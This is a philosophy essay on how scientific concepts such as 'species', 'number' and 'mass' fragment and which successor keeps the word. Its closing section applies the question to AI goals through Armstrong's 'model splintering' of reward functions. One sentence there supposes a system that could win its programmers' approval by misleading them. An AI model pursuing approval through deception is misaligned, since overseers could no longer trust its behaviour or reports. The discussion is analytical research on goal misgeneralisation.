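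1. **Every definition fails somewhere.** Researchers look for a definition that covers all the clear cases and nothing else. Someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, and someone else asks about the Pope. New definitions meet new counterexamples, so rival definitions accumulate.
2. **Researchers start to judge definitions by their usefulness.** A definition usually arrives together with cases that it handles well, and it goes on handling those cases after someone finds a counterexample elsewhere.
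3. **Several definitions turn out to be useful.** Scientists introduce a word when they know only a few of the phenomena in their field. Later they meet others that are closely related but slightly different, and they use the same word to explain those too.

"Life" illustrates the third step. A biologist who makes artificial cells can see whether they evolve, so a definition of life based on evolution suits her. That definition is much less useful for a search on another planet, which would end long before anyone could see evolution happen.

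This account fits "species" well but "number" less well. Mathematicians have exact definitions of cardinal and ordinal number, and these have no counterexamples. "Number" split because Cantor extended counting to collections that nobody had known how to count. This is closer to Novick's account, in which scientists carry a concept into a new field. Taylor and Vickers can accept that "number" split this way, because they don't claim that fragmentation always follows their three steps.

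Their prediction that fragmentation will become common is harder to assess. They support it partly with a list of 20 concepts, ten fairly settled and ten more disputed. But philosophers tend to write about concepts that already cause trouble, so the list is a poor sample of scientific concepts in general. The third step supports the prediction better. It also implies, as they accept, that there is no reason for a concept with no theoretical role, such as "boiled egg", to fragment.

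### When to retire the word

Taylor and Vickers distinguish four things people can do with the old word once its concept has fragmented:

- keep it and carry on as before,
- keep it but stop giving it any theoretical work,
- replace it with modified forms, such as "biospecies" for the interbreeding concept and "phylospecies" for common descent,
- stop using it altogether.

Pluralists choose one of the first two and eliminativists one of the last two. The name "eliminativist" can mislead, because philosophers also use it for people who deny that something exists. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, argues that dissolving a category is different and needs its own name. A chemist who gave up phlogiston denied that the substance existed, but a biologist who stops saying "species" doesn't deny that some animals breed with each other or share ancestors. Ramsey finds it ironic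 that people who object to putting different things under one label have put their own view under the same label as a different one.

Taylor and Vickers recommend retiring a word in some contexts and keeping it in others. They offer two heuristics for deciding when, each of which holds other things being equal:

1. The more theoretical roles a word has, the stronger the case for retiring it.
2. The more an argument depends on the word, the stronger the case for retiring it there.

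Both heuristics are meant to prevent people from arguing while using the same word in different senses. A word with many roles is likely to take on a slightly different meaning in each, and a slight difference matters most when a conclusion depends on it. The second heuristic applies especially to questions such as "Is Pluto a planet?", where people disagree only about whether something counts.

People use numbers to count, order and measure things, so the first heuristic seems to favour retiring the word "number" because it has many roles. That would mean retiring it even from primary schools, which would be absurd. Several roles can do harm only where they lead to different answers, and for finite collections size and place never do. The heuristic needs this qualification, and Taylor and Vickers's reason for the heuristic suggests that they could accept one.

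The second heuristic, retiring the word, works better. The answer to "Are there as many even numbers as whole numbers?" depends entirely on what "as many" means. Without that phrase, we can ask whether the two collections have the same cardinal, which they do, or the same numerosity, which they don't. Retiring the word also helps with Gödel's argument, whose first step looks neutral only when it uses the word "number" without qualification. If the step is about cardinal numbers, it is true but assumes what he wants to show, and if it is about numerosities, a supporter of that theory will reject it.

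"Species" also has many roles. Biologists use it to explain evolution and to classify organisms, and California's wildlife commission used it to decide which bumblebees to protect. How much depends on the word varies a great deal. A birdwatcher with a field guide can use it safely, but it causes trouble in an argument like this one:

- The members of a species produce offspring with each other.
- These all-female lizards are a species.
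- So these lizards produce offspring with each other.

The first premise is true under the interbreeding concept and the second under the common-descent concept, but the conclusion is false. If the first premise used "biospecies" and the second used "phylospecies", nobody would be tempted to draw that conclusion.

Few biologists would make such an obvious mistake. Taylor and Vickers worry more about differences too small to notice, and their main example comes from the philosophy of physics. Mathias Frisch claimed in 2005 that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory, and Gordon Belot and others disagreed. According to Vickers, the two sides included almost the same things in "classical electrodynamics", but the small difference made Frisch's version of the theory inconsistent and Belot's consistent.

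Marc Ereshefsky's changing views on "species" show how the two heuristics can lead to a compromise. In the 1990s he wanted biologists to give up the word. By 2010 he saw no pressing need for that, provided they used it carefully, because it was so well established in teaching, field guides and laws. Taylor and Vickers think he had good reasons both times. Biologists can keep the word in field guides and laws but avoid it in a paper about how asexual organisms evolve.

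### Whether a definition is enough

A less drastic remedy is to keep the word and state what it means. A biologist could write at the start of a paper, "By 'species' I mean a group whose members interbreed", and use the word in that sense throughout.

Taylor and Vickers reject this for two reasons. First, readers bring their own assumptions to a familiar word, even when the writer has defined it. Frisch had explained how he was using "theory", but other philosophers still took him to mean something else. Second, a word with several roles needs several definitions. It causes confusion unless the writer gives the right definition, and once the definition is given, the word is redundant.

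The first reason depends heavily on one episode. Mathematicians give familiar words such as "group" and "field" special definitions and rarely misunderstand each other. This may be because the definitions are so far from the everyday meanings that readers notice the difference. Defining "species" by interbreeding is close to what many readers already believe, so they may slip back into their own usage without noticing. Special definitions are therefore least reliable as a remedy where the meanings are most alike, which is also where Taylor and Vickers expect the most trouble.

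The second reason is weaker. A word with a stated definition is no more redundant than a new word, which also needs a definition. "Biospecies" is short for "species, in the interbreeding sense", and it helps by reminding the reader of the definition every time it appears. "Cardinal number" does the same, and it also shows that the concept belongs with ordinary counting, which a completely new word would not.

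### What people lose with the word

Taylor and Vickers think retiring a word does little harm. Writers have to use longer phrases and can no longer ask certain questions, such as what species really are. Taylor and Vickers regard most of these as bad questions and think people can replace the others with more specific ones.

But a word that serves two purposes also lets people reason from one to the other. A child who counts chairs aloud and ends with "seven" gives each chair a place, then uses the last place to say how many chairs there are. If she learned one set of words for places and an unrelated set for sizes, she would also have to learn that the two always agree. With a single set she can skip that step, and she will never go wrong as long as the collection is finite. The inference from place to size and back fails in general for infinite collections, so mathematicians lose nothing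 by using separate terms there.

The link between shared ancestry and interbreeding is less reliable for "species", but biologists still use it. A zoologist who learns from two finches' ancestry that they belong to one species will expect them to be able to breed, and she will usually be right. With separate words she could draw the same conclusion, but she would have to state the connection as a further belief about finches. That would help with asexual organisms, because it would make her check whether the belief applied, but in everyday work with birds it would mostly be extra effort. In defending "gene", Brigandt raises a related problem with using separate words, which is that researchers in different fields need some common words to talk to each other.

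A word may also name something that connects the pieces. Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should give up the term "concept" because it covers three different kinds of stored knowledge. For dogs, these would be knowledge of what dogs are typically like, memories of particular dogs, and beliefs about what causes dogs to be as they are. He thinks psychologists have wasted effort arguing over which of these is the real concept. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, agrees that this dispute is pointless but would keep the word. He thinks psychologists should classify stored knowledge by how its parts work together in memory, and he finds no relevant difference between the three kinds in this respect.

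If Löhr is right, a psychologist who used only the three narrower terms would have no name for what joins them, whereas Machery's view implies that there is nothing further to name. Taylor and Vickers's heuristics can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how much confusion a word is likely to cause, and the disagreement is about whether a person's knowledge of dogs works as one unit in memory.

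## Does the original purpose decide who keeps the word?

Machery and Löhr disagree about whether psychologists should keep the word "concept" at all. When people keep an old word, they have to decide which successor gets it, and the function rule gives it to the one that serves the old concept's function. The best support for this rule comes from several philosophers who think that a concept's function matters more than its extension. However, most of them were asking whether a person who revises a concept is still talking about the same subject, not which successor should keep the word.

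### The charge of changing the subject

Carnap wanted to replace inexact concepts with more exact ones, as zoologists had done with "fish". P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a scientific substitute doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, because offering one changes the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, quote a more general version of this objection from Herman Cappelen, who worries that answers containing a revised word only seem to answer the old questions, because the word is the same but now stands for something else.

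Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, illustrates the worry with an imaginary philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. At first Erika takes "free will" to mean the capacity to do otherwise. She then decides that the term fits people's intuitions better if it means being the sole source of one's actions, and answers that free will is compatible with determinism. A critic can say that Erika has left the original question open, because her answer doesn't concern the capacity to do otherwise.

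Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, sets out the objection roughly as follows, where "engineering" a concept means deliberately improving it:

1. To engineer a concept is just to replace it with another.
2. Replacing a concept changes the topic.
3. Engineering a concept requires keeping the topic.
4. So nobody can engineer a concept.

A weaker version says only that changing the topic is bad, and concludes that conceptual engineering is bad too.

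The objection is harder to answer when a concept splits, because the old question may have opposite answers depending on which successor we use. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers if "as many" refers to cardinality, but not if it refers to numerosity. Galileo's question has two conflicting answers if both are on his topic, and remains unanswered if neither is.

Huang (2023) writes in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium* that a prevailing reply to the objection appeals to the concept's proper function, but that this reply has its own problem.

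### Five versions of the functional reply

Haslanger's main example is "family". In recent decades people have come to count more kinds of household as families. Haslanger thinks the concept has kept its function, since it still helps people process information about how domestic life is organised, including intimacy, raising children and handing down property. She concludes that one concept evolved, and so rejects the first step of the argument. She adopts her test for finding a concept's function from Amie Thomasson, who also identifies concepts by function.

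Michael Prinzing regards concepts as tools for thinking. He takes a concept's function to be what it was originally for, whether or not anyone designed it. He counts two concepts as the same if they have the same function, even if they apply to different things.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp look instead at how a concept became part of people's practices. They call this its etiological function. Biologists explain organs in a similar way. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

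Jennifer Nado's view is the least restrictive. She thinks concepts are tools with no built-in function, so the useful question is who is using a concept and for what. A hammer that holds down papers is working as a paperweight, though nobody made it for that. Nado accepts that a new concept may change the subject, but she thinks this doesn't matter as long as people can still do what they need to do.

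These views can assign different functions to the same word. Prinzing's account gives "planet" its ancient function of telling moving lights from fixed ones. Simion and Kelp's gives it a later function, probably describing the bodies that go round the Sun. Nado would count every current use.

Prinzing also explains how keeping a concept's function is supposed to preserve the topic. If the revised concept has the old function, it is the same concept, and people who use the same concept to ask a question are asking about the same subject. But this argument is about concepts and doesn't settle which word to use for them. In the fishing village, the concept of safe shellfish does the old job, so Prinzing could say that it is the old concept, but the villagers still call it "cleanshell".

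Steffen Koch points out that debates about topics conflate three issues: whether a revision is justified, whether the result is still the same concept, and whether people should go on using the old word. A philosopher could therefore accept that function preserves the topic but still reject the function rule.

### Whether concepts have functions

Cappelen doubts that a concept has a function beyond letting people talk about what it applies to. The concept of salmon, in his example, lets people talk about salmon. Nado can accept this, because people certainly have purposes and use concepts to achieve them. In a dissertation on how to assess words, Kazankov (2025) takes up the comparison between concepts and tools, and argues that an account of conceptual function must fit how people generally understand tools. In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) asks whether a concept's affordances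 should also guide its revision. "Affordances" is a term from psychology for the things an object allows people to do, which can include uses nobody has yet made of it.

But if any use counts as a function, a concept will usually have several. Prinzing discusses "marriage", which people use to keep track of a legal status, a religious sacrament and an exclusive romantic relationship. Because some of these purposes conflict, he is inclined to think the word already expresses more than one concept.

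This is plausible for "marriage", where people have long disagreed openly about the purposes. It is less helpful for "mother", because the word's uses in custody, inheritance and medicine never conflicted before egg donation. Prinzing could say that the concept split when these uses began to conflict, but he would still need a reason to treat one use as the old concept's function. Past use doesn't provide that reason, since all three uses picked out the same woman.

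### Broad and narrow descriptions

Belleri grants that concepts may have functions but doubts that anyone can establish when two functions are the same. On Haslanger's description, "family" had the same function in 1952 as in 2019. But in 1952 people in Western countries coordinated domestic life according to heterosexual norms and a legal system centred on marriage. Someone could therefore say that the concept's function was to keep track of domestic life organised in that way, and that the concept has since acquired a new function. Both descriptions have support, Haslanger's broader one from how people used the word and the narrower one from the laws and customs of the time.

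Philosophers sometimes try to avoid this difficulty by appealing to a concept's "central" or "proper" function. Belleri replies that people would still disagree about what is central, since those with different religious and political views dispute whether marriage is central to the concept of a family. A defender of functions can also say that the function is the same relative to certain aims, but Belleri asks why those aims matter more than others.

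Choosing a successor raises the same difficulty here as it did with jade. Belleri thinks a critic can nearly always find a rival description of a word's function, but this doesn't make every description equally good. The function of the villagers' word could be to pick out shellfish that are safe to eat raw in summer, or to pick out only the blue ones that are safe. When a guest fell ill, the villagers asked whether he had really eaten sorrin, so they were willing to withdraw the word from shellfish that looked right but did harm. This is evidence that safety mattered more to them than colour when they applied the feast rule. The evidence predates the traders' arrival, so nobody could have chosen it to fit the outcome.

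Often there is no such evidence, because if two features had always gone together and nobody had suspected otherwise, people had no occasion to show which one they cared about. Belleri's objection is therefore strongest for the concepts most likely to split without warning.

### Ties and divided functions

Two successors may serve the original purpose equally well, as nephrite and jadeite did for carvers and their customers. This creates a logical problem for Prinzing. If the concepts of nephrite and jadeite each had the same function as the old concept of jade, each would be identical to it, and so they would be identical to each other. But they can't be identical if mineralogists use them to tell two stones apart.

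Prinzing could answer that this use gives the two concepts functions that the old one lacked. In that case, neither is the old concept, which survives as the broader concept of jade that jewellers still use. This answer fits the history of the word well, but only because people still had a use for the broader concept.

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye identify concepts by their origin, which avoids the problem. They count three concepts of mass, the one Newton introduced and two later ones, each with its own origin. On their view, a concept can change its function or extension and remain the same concept. But if both successors are new, origin can't determine which should be called "mass".

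Nado, by contrast, says that functions can be "rejected, traded off, split, combined, reshuffled", so no single successor has to do everything the old concept did. For example, cardinal and ordinal numbers each serve some of the functions of "number". She considers losing a function a drawback only if people still need it and no other concept makes up for the loss.

Rest mass and energy likewise each fill part of the role that Newtonian mass had. By Nado's standard, the move to rest mass was good, and it would have been equally good if physicists had given rest mass another name.

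Kocurek objects that Nado's flexibility only postpones the problem, because Nado still has to say how much loss of function is acceptable. She can answer that it depends on what people need, which is reasonable advice for someone designing a set of concepts. But then the old function no longer decides the result, since people may judge that they can do without that function.

### Bad and obsolete functions

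Sometimes people should abandon a concept's original purpose. Racial classifications served partly to justify oppression, and nobody should want a successor that does this better. Haslanger has instead proposed definitions of race and gender meant to help people identify injustice.

McPherson and Plunkett give the example of slurs. On some theories, contempt is part of a slur's meaning. If so, people who reclaim the word may want to break with its old topic, and they choose it over a new word partly because of its history.

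Other functions become obsolete. The Chinese nobility stopped burying their dead in jade suits, and astronomers no longer need a word for the seven wandering lights. An engineer could restrict the function rule to purposes that people still have good reason to pursue. That is sensible, but someone then has to judge which purposes are worth pursuing, and whether a purpose came first matters little to that judgment.

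### The same function with another topic

Kocurek argues that keeping a concept's role is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the topic. He uses David Lewis's account, on which a topic divides all possible situations into groups that are alike with respect to that topic. If the topic is the weather, two situations belong in the same group when they have the same weather. "It is raining" is on topic because, within each group, it is true in every situation or false in every situation. "Aliens are invading" is off topic because two situations could have the same weather but differ in whether aliens are invading.

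Kocurek applies this to decisions about words. In 2006 astronomers were asking which definition should go with "planet". He imagines that they also wanted a new name for the old category, the one that had included Pluto, and chose "classical planet" (a different use of the phrase from the one that members voted down in Prague). Whether a proposal is on topic depends on which question people are discussing:

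| Question | Proposal: give "planet" a new definition | Proposal: call the old category "classical planets" |
|---|---|---|
| Which definition should "planet" have? | on topic | off topic |
| What should we call the old category? | off topic | on topic |

The role in this example is being the meaning of a particular word. In the bottom row, the proposal that keeps this role is off topic, and the one that gives the old category a new role is on topic.

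Haslanger and Prinzing could reply that being the meaning of "planet" isn't a function in their sense, because it isn't something the concept does for people. That reply is fair, but it doesn't work against a similar example from the village. Suppose a healer inspects all the food before each feast, and the villagers change their rule to permit only food she has approved. The concept of approved food keeps guests from falling ill, as the concept of sorrin did, perhaps more reliably. Yet someone who asks about approved food is asking about the healer's decisions, and approved food includes bread. A functionalist could describe the old function more narrowly, as picking out safe shellfish, but then needs a reason to prefer that description, and Belleri's objection applies again.

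### What keeps an inquiry on its topic

Function may not guarantee that people keep to the same topic. Cappelen relies instead on ordinary reports of what people say. Suppose one speaker calls Serena strong compared with other tennis players, and another calls her strong compared with celebrities. They mean different things by "strong", but it is natural to report that both said Serena is strong. Cappelen concludes that a topic can stay the same even when a word's extension changes.

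Belleri replies that such reports are unstable. The United Nations has defined torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. In 2002 the US Department of Justice required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Suppose a prisoner suffers organ failure and both bodies write that he was tortured. Loosely speaking, they have said the same thing. But a journalist may want to stress that they haven't, because they would have contradicted each other if his organs had survived. Cappelen accepts that people can contest whether two speakers share a topic. Belleri thinks they can do so in practically every case, which leaves Cappelen's account of little use for deciding any of them.

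Belleri proposes that some inquiries allow for changes of meaning from the start. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants an answer in the current sense of "fish". The astronomers in Prague, by contrast, asked what a planet is because they were dissatisfied with the current definition. Belleri grants that they may have changed the subject, but she thinks they continued the same inquiry because they still aimed to answer their original question. Kocurek prefers to say that "What is a planet?" has two readings, one about the facts and one about how to interpret the word.

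This answers the charge that the astronomers were confused or evasive. It doesn't help them choose a definition, because supporters of the dynamical and geophysical concepts can both want to answer the question and still disagree about the answer. Belleri also admits that a change of meaning can go too far. If people redefine "fish" while asking whether whales are fish, they may do better to drop the question and ask whether whales breathe through gills.

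McPherson and Plunkett think "topic continuity" should stand for several things that people can reasonably care about when a word changes its meaning:

- whether speakers still understand each other, avoid merely verbal disputes and can report what earlier speakers believed,
- whether the word still represents the same things, or at least what mattered to the people who used it,
- whether people can still draw the inferences they are used to drawing with it.

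The interests of the people in a conversation determine how much weight each factor has in whether a revision keeps the topic. In the case of mass, a particle physicist who wants one value for each kind of particle could say that the switch to rest mass kept the topic. A teacher whose pupils have learned that momentum is mass times velocity could say that it didn't, because the pupils can no longer work out momentum that way. On McPherson and Plunkett's account, both may be right in their own conversations. The two philosophers add that topic continuity is only one consideration among several, so a revision that changes the topic may still be the best one.

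Koch recommends that conceptual engineers stop theorising about topics. Kocurek agrees that they needn't search for a general limit on revision, but he thinks topics still explain which proposals address the question at hand. This is of limited help when a concept splits, because more than one successor can be on topic. For somebody comparing infinite collections, a concept of number that applied only to prime ministers would be off topic, but cardinals and numerosities are both on topic, and only one of them can be the standard answer to "how many".

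### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases from science and mathematics. The last column lists the influences with the best evidence, and most cases had more than one.

| Word | Purposes before the split | Main successors | Who kept the word | Who took over the role | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade | ornament, prestige, ritual, trade | nephrite, jadeite | both | both in carving and trade; each separately in mineralogy | habits of carvers and merchants |
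| Fish | talking about animals caught or seen in water | water animal, gilled vertebrate | gilled vertebrate in everyday speech; broader categories in some laws | gilled vertebrate in zoology; legal categories in statutes | fruitfulness for zoologists, then educated usage; legislators and courts |
| Planet | telling moving lights from fixed ones; later, describing the Solar System | dynamical and geophysical concepts | the IAU's largely dynamical concept, officially | dynamical for how systems form, geophysical for comparing worlds | a vote, which many scientists still dispute |
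| Mass | calculating motion with a quantity on which all observers agree | rest mass, relativistic mass | at first relativistic mass, later rest mass | rest mass, together with energy | usefulness in particle physics |
| Gene | predicting inheritance | classical and molecular concepts | both, depending on context | classical for inheritance, molecular for gene products | a change in what biologists wanted to explain |
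| Homology | comparing and classifying species | common ancestry, shared development, similar sequences | all three, in different fields | common ancestry | the old purpose at first, then new ones in new fields |
| Number | giving size and place | cardinal, ordinal | both, with qualifying words | cardinal for size, ordinal for place | Cantor's theory and its fruitfulness |
| Species | classifying organisms and explaining their evolution | interbreeding, common descent | both, depending on context | divided between them | established use in teaching, field guides and laws |

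"Homology" is the best case for the function rule, since biologists after Darwin kept the word for the concept that served the original purpose. But developmental and molecular biologists still used the word for their own purposes.

With "mass", the rule describes physicists' first choice, relativistic mass, but not the lasting one.

"Fish" is the clearest counterexample, if the word's original purpose was to say where an animal lives and how to catch it. The concept of a water animal still serves that purpose, but it lost the word in everyday English. A defender of the rule could say that the original purpose was to predict what an unfamiliar animal would be like, which the concept of a gilled vertebrate does better. This defence needs evidence that speakers wanted to know about an animal's anatomy before anatomists described it to them.

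In the other cases the rule gives no single answer. The successors of "jade" serve the old purpose equally well, the successors of "number" and "species" divide it between them, and the successors of "planet" have nothing to do with wandering lights. The classical concept of the gene still does its old job and kept the word, but now shares the word with a concept that does a different job. Like Taylor and Vickers's list of concepts, these eight words aren't a fair sample. Where one successor obviously did the old job, people may have given it the word without comment.

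### What function competes with

Scientific fruitfulness had more influence than the original purpose on which concept kept the words "fish", "mass" and "number". Functionalists may answer that fruitfulness is a kind of function, since a concept can serve to help scientists generalise. But it is often a new function. A rule that let the word follow any function people come to value would fit almost every outcome, because people rarely give a word to a concept they have no use for.

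Continuity with familiar examples is another reason to prefer a successor. It explains some of the resistance to no longer calling Pluto a planet, and it would have favoured continuing to call whales fish. But it often can't settle the choice, because a concept usually splits after a long period in which its features coincided, and the successors therefore fit most of the familiar examples equally well. Rest mass and relativistic mass, for instance, are almost equal for every object that Newton could weigh. Familiar examples help only when one successor would exclude something that people are used to including, and people then have to decide how much that matters.

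An official decision or a habit can settle how a word is used even if no one gives a reason for it. The IAU's vote in Prague determined what textbooks would say about Pluto, and California's courts ruled that the state could protect bumblebees as fish. People can still ask whether the officials chose well, and the officials may have had a purpose in mind. The IAU had several, including setting a rule for naming Eris and producing a list of planets that the public would accept.

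Habit can keep a word attached to one successor concept after another has become more useful. People still say "simultaneous" without mentioning a frame of reference, and jewellers say "jade" for two minerals. This does little harm, since everyday events happen at low speeds and most customers want an attractive stone. Habit does more harm when people act on the difference, as buyers do when they pay extra for "Hetian jade".

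### Whether function did decide and whether it should

The cases give limited support to the function rule as a prediction of which successor will keep the word. Function often affects which concepts people keep, since they rarely abandon a useful one altogether, but this has more to do with the role than with the word. Zoologists, carvers and geneticists all found ways to continue their earlier work, whichever concept had the plain name.

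The rule can be right as a recommendation even if people seldom follow it. The best argument for it is that old texts and habits outlast the split. Suppose someone finds an old copy of the village's feast rule, which says that guests may eat sorrin. Following the feast rule can make guests ill if "sorrin" now means any blue shellfish, but it would still be safe if the villagers had moved the word to the safe shellfish.

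Moving a word away from its original role causes a similar problem in physics. A student who takes "momentum is mass times velocity" from an old textbook and uses rest mass, which is what "mass" now means, will get a result 20% too low for a body moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. Physicists accepted this problem because the new usage was simpler for their own work and they could rewrite the textbooks.

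So the recommendation is strongest when many people will keep using old rules that nobody revises, the purpose of those rules is still worth serving, and one successor serves it clearly better than the others. It is weaker when people can easily update whatever depends on the word. The villagers, for example, had only one rule to rewrite, and keeping "sorrin" for the blue shellfish meant nobody had to unlearn a word they used whenever they saw the shell.

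Legislators can sometimes avoid the choice by stating the purpose in the rule. The village could permit "any shellfish that is safe to eat raw in summer" and leave out both names. But "safe" can split too. If a shellfish turned up that was safe for adults but dangerous for children, the villagers would have to decide what they had meant by the word.

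## Bleggs and rubes: how an AI system's goal splinters

In *Disguised Queries*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, imagines a factory worker who, unlike the fishing villagers with their feast rule, has to apply a rule without knowing its purpose. She sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" and one for red cubes called "rubes". She soon notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

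One day a purple egg arrives. It isn't a blegg by the definition the worker learned, because it isn't blue. Susan, the senior sorter, calls it a blegg anyway, because it has all the other features. The worker asks why anyone needs to sort these objects. Susan eventually mentions that bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both of which are useful in industry.

### Why the factory sorts

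If the worker now defines "blegg" as "object containing vanadium", she excludes the roughly 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs that contain palladium instead. Suppose the factory's scanner finds palladium in a blue, furred egg. The worker should put it in the rube bin, because that is where the palladium goes. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow about as often as the others, so she should treat the egg as a blegg when guessing whether it will glow.

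Yudkowsky concludes that people who ask "Is this object a blegg?" may want to know different things on different occasions. If they didn't want to know anything further, they would have no reason to care about the answer.

Each reason for sorting therefore gives "blegg" a different successor. Yudkowsky's factory sorts for the metal, but another factory might sell the glowing objects as night lights, or the blue ones to a toymaker. The table shows where three objects would go. Stuart Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, present the last object as a puzzle.

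| Object | Sorting for metal | Sorting for glow | Sorting for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, furred, glowing egg with vanadium | blegg bin | blegg bin | blegg bin |
| Blue, furred, glowing egg with palladium | rube bin | blegg bin | blegg bin |
| Red, furred, dark egg with vanadium | blegg bin | rube bin | rube bin |

Someone who knows the factory's purpose and an object's contents can work out which bin the object belongs in, but those facts don't determine what to call it. The workers could keep calling the second object a blegg while throwing it in the rube bin, because a colleague who hears the name will know what the object looks and feels like.

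Appearance also still helps the worker choose a bin. In Yudkowsky's figures, 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard bleggs contain vanadium, so without a scanner she should still put them in the blegg bin. She is then unsure what the egg contains, though not what she is looking for.

### Giving the job to a robot

Suppose a robot takes over the sorting. Its designers state its goal with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. They train it on ordinary bleggs and rubes and reward it for each rube it collects. Every rube in training is red, smooth and cubic, and none of them glows, so the rewards don't show which of these features matter. The designers may have been judging by colour alone. The robot is in the same position as the new worker, except that it can't ask Susan unless its designers give it a way to.

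Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a goal stop occurring together. He describes it as a move from one imperfect model of the world to another. Many theories of AI start from an ideal reasoner that already has every possible hypothesis, and treat real systems as approximations to it. Armstrong thinks this hides the difficulty of deciding what an old goal implies about a new feature. He compares such decisions to human moral reasoning, in which people start with rules of thumb and extend them when they meet cases the rules don't cover.

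### Models, refinements and refactorings

In Armstrong's formalism, a model M consists of three things, written {F, E, Q}:

- **F** is a set of features, the properties the model can describe.
- **E** is a set of environments, the situations in which the model is roughly valid.
- **Q** gives probabilities. It states how likely some facts are, given others.

A simple model of gases has four features: pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. Its environments are ordinary temperatures and pressures. Its Q is the ideal gas law, in which any three of the features determine the fourth.

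Armstrong defines splintering in four steps. He marks the new model with a star, but a prime (′) is easier to read here.

1. **Refinement.** A model M′ refines M if it covers all the old situations and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q links the two by taking a situation in the new model to its counterpart in the old one. For example, van der Waals's equations add a feature for the space that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of oxygen and a litre of nitrogen are then two situations, and q takes both to the old "litre of gas". Every old situation must have at least one new counterpart, but some new situations may have no old one.
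2. **Refactoring.** Let R be the old reward function. A new reward function R′ refactors R if R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every new situation e′ that has an old counterpart. In other words, it gives the old scores in the old situations. It may give any scores at all in the others.
3. **Natural refactoring.** A refactoring is natural if it is also simple to state in terms of the new features and the old reward. It only needs to match the old scores approximately.
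4. **Splintering.** The new model splinters R if R has more than one natural refactoring and these give clearly different scores somewhere.

A single feature can splinter too. Armstrong treats the feature as a reward function that scores 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, then applies the same four steps. His examples can therefore include rest mass in Newtonian mechanics.

### Two ways to score a rube

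One way to continue the robot's training is to give each object 1 point if it is red and 0 if it is not. Another, which Armstrong uses to show how strange a successful rule can be, is this:

score = cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red

Each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. Although the second rule subtracts a point for redness, it agrees with the first about everything the robot saw in training:

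| Object | Red only | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 2 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

There are infinitely many such rules. Any weights for red, smooth, cube and dark will work if they add up to 1, for example −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, because an ordinary rube has all four features and scores 1, while an ordinary blegg has none and scores 0.

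The mixed rule can also work outside training. Suppose the robot sees an object in poor light and can tell only that it is red. The robot can still use Q, its record of which features go together. If nearly all red objects are smooth, dark cubes, it can infer that this one probably is too, so the expected score is close to 1 even though the robot hasn't observed the object's other features. The rule goes wrong only when the correlations in Q no longer hold.

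Adding features doesn't always cause splintering. The robot might learn to distinguish red from reddish purple and blue from bluish purple. If the reddish purple objects are all smooth, dark cubes and the bluish purple ones are all furred, glowing eggs, the natural rules still agree about every object the robot meets.

Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI system that earns a reward whenever someone clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" in a survey. The system then starts to record smiles, and finds that the people who smile are almost exactly the people who click. The reward might now be for clicks, smiles or a mixture, but the choice makes no difference as long as the two coincide. It matters when smiling people leave before they reach the survey, or bored people click at random.

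A reward can also splinter when two of its parts never applied in the same situation during training. Armstrong imagines a system that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In training it earned points for enforcing the law in some situations and for making people happy in others. When it has to arrest somebody and the arrest will make him unhappy, the training doesn't show how to weigh one goal against the other. Similarly, the way people used "mother" before egg donation didn't show how to weigh giving birth against being the genetic parent.

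More knowledge can sometimes reunite the parts of a split goal. The same system might learn that its programmers approve of both enforcing the law and making people happy, and take their approval as the single goal behind both. That would settle the conflict, but the programmers might not want a system that aims at their approval, which it could get by misleading them.

### Why a continuation has to be natural

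Without the third step, almost any change would splinter any reward. Armstrong imagines adding one object to environments with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. If the object is an ordinary rube, the rule "count the red objects" includes it, but "count the red objects, except this one" fits the training just as well and excludes it. The same problem arises if training continues for a few more seconds, since a rule could change at the moment when training was supposed to end.

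The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary predictions. He called something "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green.

In *18*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2022) put a similar case to Armstrong. Someone has always wanted a high bank balance. He may always want one, or he may want one only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and want a low one after that. The blockchain reaches a new length nearly every day, so such a reversal could happen on nearly any day.

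Armstrong's answer was to ignore reversals without evidence. A man who was going to change his mind on a certain date would probably have left some sign of it. Complicated rules are also less likely than simple ones, though Armstrong didn't want to depend much on this. His stronger argument was that human preferences rarely reverse for no reason, and that people would say they didn't want theirs to. When Filan asked how to program this into an AI system, Armstrong suggested several criteria but no exact rule. He also admitted that people use their own judgment to decide that the length of a blockchain is irrelevant.

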